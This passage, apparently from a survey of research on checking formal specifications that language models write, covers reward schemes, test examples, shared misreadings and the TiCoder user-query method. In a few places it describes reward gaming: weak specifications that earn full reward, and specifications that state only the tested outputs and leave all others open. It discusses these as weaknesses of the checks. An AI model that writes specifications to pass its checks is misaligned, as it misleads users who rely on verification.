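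A program that searches a list for a name shows why a graded score can help when the implication checks no longer do. The reference specification required only that if the program returns true, the name is in the list. It rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with the implication checks added that the program must return true if the first item matches. This specification was stronger than the reference, so it earned full reward, although it rejected only five of the eight. The SpecRL model's specification required the program to return true if and only if the name is in the list, and it rejected all eight.

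### Examples that test the stated meaning

In most of the earlier cases, a program that could judge any state made up for having too few labelled examples. Here, labelled examples expose faults in the specification itself. A proof that code meets a postcondition covers every input but cannot show that the postcondition is too weak. A single example can show this if the postcondition accepts a wrong output, even though the example covers only one input.

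The wrong outputs in SpecRL come from the code. If examples come from the task description instead, people can use them to check a specification before anyone writes the code. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) uses four kinds of example, illustrated by a program that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Example | Correct verdict | Faulty specification it exposes |
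|---|---|---|
| A sorted list with repeated numbers | Accept the input | Precondition requires each number to be larger than the last |
| An unsorted list | Reject the input | Precondition checks only the length |
| −1 for a number not in the list | Accept the output | Postcondition does not allow −1 |
| A later position of a repeated number | Reject the output | Postcondition allows any matching position |

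For the last kind, somebody has to find wrong outputs that a faulty specification would accept. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) samples random outputs and makes small changes to the correct one, which assumes that each input has only one correct output. Lahiri's earlier paper, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), describes a case where that assumption fails. If two lists share the elements 4 and 5, both [4, 5] and [5, 4] are correct, so a test that allowed only one of them would fail a perfect specification. Lahiri therefore scores a specification by the fraction of changed outputs it rejects, and reports that this approach found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones that the human labelling had missed.

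The examples are still a finite set, so this reward has the same weakness as any reward that checks examples. A specification could state the right output for each tested input and leave all others open, much as language models listed the eastbound trains. Dafny would accept it, because each statement is true of the program. The model in SpecRL does not see the tests, so it would have to guess the inputs. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting every test does not prove a specification accurate.

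### When the specification and its tests share a mistake

A specification can also pass both checks and still state the wrong meaning. Huang and colleagues' tests measure whether a specification fits the code, which may itself be wrong. If their program had a bug and returned 4 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the tests could treat the correct answer, 5, as a wrong output. A specification of what the user wanted would then fail verification, while an exact description of the bug could receive full reward.

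Models are prone to this even when they can read the requirement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement together with code that violated it, so a faithful specification should make verification fail. Only about a third to a half of the syntactically valid specifications were right, and every model produced a right specification for only about a quarter of all the faulty programs. Many unfaithful specifications also failed verification, so failure to verify was not good evidence that the model had understood the requirement.

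The problem remains when the specification is written from the description instead of the code, because a description can have two readings. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. If the user wants the second but a language model assumes the first and writes the specification, the tests and the code accordingly, the code passes every check. The model's tests may even list [1, 3, 4] as a wrong output, so more tests would only enforce the mistake more strictly.

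Having someone else write the tests helps only if they understand the sentence differently. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) examined 14 LLM-generated test cases that conflicted with their reference. Nine were for the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues", where the model took "colleagues" to mean any other professor. Many of the researchers' students had made the same mistake.

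*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) shows how well an independent second reading can work. It audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with specifications that people wrote in Lean, another language with machine-checked proofs. AI agents wrote their own specification from each description and tried to prove it equivalent to the human one. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. As with the reference queries in BIRD, some of the faults were misreadings of the text, in this case 21. More often the writers had made a mistake in the code, such as writing "P and Q" where they meant "if P, then Q".

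Checking by proof whether a program met the human specification exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. For most of the others, the agents produced a program and a valid proof that it met the flawed specification. Comparing the human specification with one written by the agent exposed more flaws but still missed some. In a few flawed problems, the agent proved the two specifications equivalent, sometimes because it had repeated the human writer's mistake. In other cases no program could meet either specification, which made them equivalent under the benchmark's definition. In another 13 problems, the human specification was sound, but the benchmark marked the agents wrong for choosing a different, defensible reading.

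*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* notes that no automatic check can compare a formula with the user's intention, because only the user knows that intention. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, therefore asks the user. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks whether a particular output is right. For example, if the task is to find the elements shared by [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], a user who rejects [2, 2] establishes that the result should not contain repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the rate at which they judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. But the questions come from disagreements between the candidates, so if all the candidates are based on the same misreading, the user never gets the question that would expose it.
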